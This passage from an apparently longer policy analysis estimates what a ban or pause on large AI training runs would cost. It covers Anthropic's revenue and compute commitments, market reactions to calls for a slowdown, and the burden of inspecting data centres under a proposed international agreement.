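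Neither position comes with a price for a pause. The delays that Larsen, Dean and Lifland estimated for their rules are amounts of time, not money. A simple calculation at least shows what a price would depend on. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion a year. Suppose that new models would let this double every year for three years, giving $941 billion in total, while a ban would leave only the growth that comes from spreading existing models:

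| Yearly growth under the ban | Revenue over three years | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $731 billion | $210 billion (22%) |
| 40% | $410 billion | $531 billion (56%) |
| None | $202 billion | $739 billion (79%) |

These growth rates are assumptions, not forecasts, and one company's revenue is a poor measure of value to society. But the loss varies more than threefold depending on how much growth comes from better models, which is what the two sides disagree about. Supporters of a limit would be right that it costs fairly little at 80%, but badly wrong at 40%.

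A short delay costs much less. Suppose all growth came from new models, revenue doubled every year, and every future model arrived six weeks late. Revenue at any later date would then be about 8% lower than without the delay (1 − 2^(−6/52)). With a one-year delay, it would be half as large. Both figures are upper estimates, since some growth surely comes from new customers for old models.

### Money already committed to future models

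Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing than its current business could afford. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives another total, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. The totals differ because the filing describes several kinds of contract. These commitments equal seven to twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

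Anthropic must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the computing. But most of its customers can cut back or leave at little or no notice, and as of June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." A ban that slowed revenue growth could therefore put Anthropic in serious trouble even though it left every existing product on sale.

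Customers might be able to use the computing freed by the limits. To use all its computing in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have had to serve customers about 3.7 times as much as it did. At that period's prices, this would have brought in about $61 billion in six months, compared with its actual revenue of $16.3 billion. But revenue was growing fast, and Epoch AI's researchers had found in May that demand for tokens was outpacing supply. Anthropic might well have filled its existing chips within a year or two, perhaps after cutting prices. Relying on today's models to fill hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of future capacity is much riskier.

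Some of investors' losses wouldn't be losses to the economy. If Anthropic couldn't pay its suppliers, they would lose money, but the chips would still work, and somebody could use them to run existing models more cheaply. Where building hadn't started, the money and electricity would be free for other uses. The waste would be in equipment that only training needs, such as some of the fast, expensive networks that join tens of thousands of chips. A sudden collapse could still hurt people outside AI, through pension funds and lenders. A limit that governments announced well in advance would give companies time to renegotiate, but like any late cut-off date, it would also encourage them to rush to train before it took effect.

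### How markets reacted to talk of a slowdown

Share prices offer some evidence of who investors think will bear the costs. Amodei called for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026, when markets were closed.

On Monday, shares in companies that supply AI data centres fell around the world. 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which draws on CNBC, reports that SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10% and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix more than 6%. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply data centres with electrical equipment, also fell. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that in New York, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD 4% and Micron about 5%, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq lost only 0.5%.

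Some of the biggest chip buyers did better. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1.4% to almost 2% that morning, though Amazon fell. To explain the split, the analyst Gil Luria predicted to Roytburg that cloud companies would respond to slower progress by using their existing data centres instead of building more, so their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending was not at risk, because other developers would use the time to catch up.

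Investors had other bad news that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected another rise in interest rates. This could explain a general fall in shares, but it doesn't easily explain why Microsoft rose while AMD fell. This difference is modest evidence for the supporters' view that existing models and data centres would keep their value, and that companies selling equipment for the next generation would bear much of the loss.

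It says little about the size of that loss, because investors were betting on whether a slowdown would happen at all. Luria doubted that the companies were really slowing down. Roughly,

fall in share price = rise in the probability of a binding limit × loss if it happens.

Nvidia's 3.3% fall implies that a binding limit would cut the company's value by about two thirds if the news made such a limit 5 percentage points more likely, or by about a sixth if the news made it 20 points more likely. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, and some of the fall had other causes.

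The halt in data-centre construction was only Luria's prediction. Six weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's filing still listed hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that investors then put $81 billion into the company's share offering. Investors may have assumed that little would change, since under the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would mostly pace itself only if the whole industry did.

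When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had postponed its next pre-training run, its shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.86%, at their highest closing price since the listing (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). An index of chip companies rose 2.74%.

So the delay didn't frighten investors, but that doesn't show they liked it. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price a week earlier and attracted bargain hunters, and they had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The market was also rising, and reports that Anthropic had found weaknesses in some newer cryptography lifted shares in security companies. The delay of at least six weeks also took nothing away from customers,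 because the company's current models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Ordinary movements in AI shares are much larger than both reactions. Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value between 6 October and 20 November, including 14% on the last day (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). 정 lists doubts about the returns on AI investment, uncertainty over Nvidia's management and fears of higher interest rates among the reasons for the market's fall in November. Since a share can lose almost half its value in six weeks for reasons like these, a one-day fall of 3% is weak evidence of what a training limit would cost.

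### Who would lose from weaker competition

A lasting ban would protect the owners of exempt models from new competitors, and customers might pay more as a result. Anthropic, for example, spent only about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If competition had halved its prices, customers would have saved about $8 billion in those six months, and Anthropic's revenue would still have been more than three times its serving costs. The company warns investors that it might have to lower its prices.

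In this example, a ban could have cost Anthropic's customers at most that $8 billion, because the owners of exempt models would still compete with one another. High prices also pay for research. Companies would need less of that money under a ban on large runs, so a government would have a stronger case for limiting their prices.

The ban would hurt followers more than leaders. In the 2025 periods that Epoch AI examined, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million, and Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million. Investors support such companies mainly because they expect better models later. Z.ai raised another $5 billion on the weekend of Amodei's essay. Anthropic could survive for some time by selling its existing models, but a follower with few customers might not. Governments that back a follower therefore have a commercial reason to refuse the treaty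 as well as a military one.

### Why inspectors must watch exempt data centres

Inspection is the cost that a narrow limit hides best. To prove that nobody is carrying out a banned run, inspectors have to account for all the chips that could be doing one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks:

- confirm that a developer made its declared model in the way it says;
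- test whether the model has the properties that the rules require;
- check that known data centres have left no large job undeclared;
- search for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

The check for undeclared jobs involves everyone with a large enough cluster, including those who never train anything, whereas only a few developers are involved in the checks on declared models.

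A data centre with 20,000 H100s that only runs a chatbot performs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days if its chips run at 40% of their peak speed. 5% of that is enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in the MIRI draft agreement. Inspectors would therefore need to know what nearly all of these chips were doing nearly all of the time. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, somebody would have to hide the same 5% for about eight years to reach it.

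Baker and colleagues describe several ways to get this information without exposing the customer's data or the model. The chips could keep records of their work. Devices on the cables could record what the chips send one another, since chips that train a model together must keep exchanging adjustments. Sensors could measure power use. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work on chips they trust, then check whether the declared jobs add up to the amount of computing that the power readings suggest. States would also use whistleblowers, interviews and their own spies.

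In principle, each of these approaches could verify compliance alone, and several together would be hard to evade. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against determined cheating, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programmes could begin sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal they are. Some companies exempt from the limits might also have to pay to replace chips that lack secure features.

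#### The 16-chip line

The MIRI draft leaves sites with up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which is two standard servers. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would reach the ban threshold in

10^24 / (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. MIRI's own figure of 730 days assumes that the chips run at their peak the whole time. Training with 8-bit numbers, for which Epoch AI gives a peak twice as high, would shorten the five years to two and a half.

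By either calculation the line is cautious, and it would catch many harmless sites. A hospital that analyses scans on 24 H100s would have its servers monitored, even though they would need to run continuously for more than three years to reach the compute threshold for a banned run. MIRI sets the line this low because somebody who linked 100 sites of 16 chips could in theory finish a banned run in 18 days. Slow connections between the sites would make this much harder, but inspectors would still want to know who was buying chips in small lots, so inspection starts with chip production and sales.

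The size at which sites must be monitored can rise in proportion to the ban threshold. If the ban were set at 10^26 FLOP, a site would need 1,600 H100s to reach the limit in five years, and many hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses would not be monitored. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for about this scale, thousands of chips over several months, so that inspectors could leave smaller projects alone. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1,000 H100s for a month, which puts MIRI's ban at or below the bottom of that range. A higher threshold would be less safe as algorithms improve, but it would spare far more people from inspection than from the ban itself.

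### What states would give up

The ban on training would change little for most countries, because none of their companies planned a run near 10^26 FLOP. They would, however, notice foreign inspectors asking about data centres that serve their banks, hospitals and ministries. Even a treaty that forbids very few activities can require a state to open many to inspection.

States have accepted inspections of permitted activities before. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons give up only the right to acquire them, but they place all their nuclear material under international safeguards, including the fuel in ordinary power stations. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial factories because some chemicals in ordinary products can also be used in weapons.

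AI inspection could be more intrusive than either. A nuclear inspector can do much of the job by weighing and counting material, but an AI inspector has to establish what a chip is computing. In a military data centre, the chip could be analysing satellite pictures of the inspector's own country. Even a simple register of chips would show a rival how much computing power the state has and where it is, which would be useful in a war.

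One partial solution is to keep military chips in small groups, with connections between the groups too slow for training. Inspectors could count the chips and test the connections without seeing what the chips were computing. The armed forces could still use a leading model, since running one takes only a few GPUs. But they would lose flexibility, and a rival would have to trust that nobody reconnected the chips after the inspectors left.

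States would also worry about who controls the system. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, particularly if the devices that monitor chips can also shut them down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under the MIRI draft, a smaller member would admit inspectors but have no vote in directing them.

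Chip ownership also complicates consent to inspections. Epoch AI points out that cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. An inspection abroad could therefore involve the host government, an American cloud company and the developer that rents the chips. This helps inspectors in one way, because a few cloud companies already hold records of who uses a large share of the world's AI chips. But a host government might object to foreign companies passing those records to an international agency, especially if its own ministries were among the customers.

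In return, a state would get good evidence that its rivals aren't secretly training a superintelligence. A government that takes that danger seriously may think this evidence is worth letting in foreign inspectors. One that doesn't would see no benefit in admitting them, and pointing out how few training runs the treaty bans is unlikely to change its mind.
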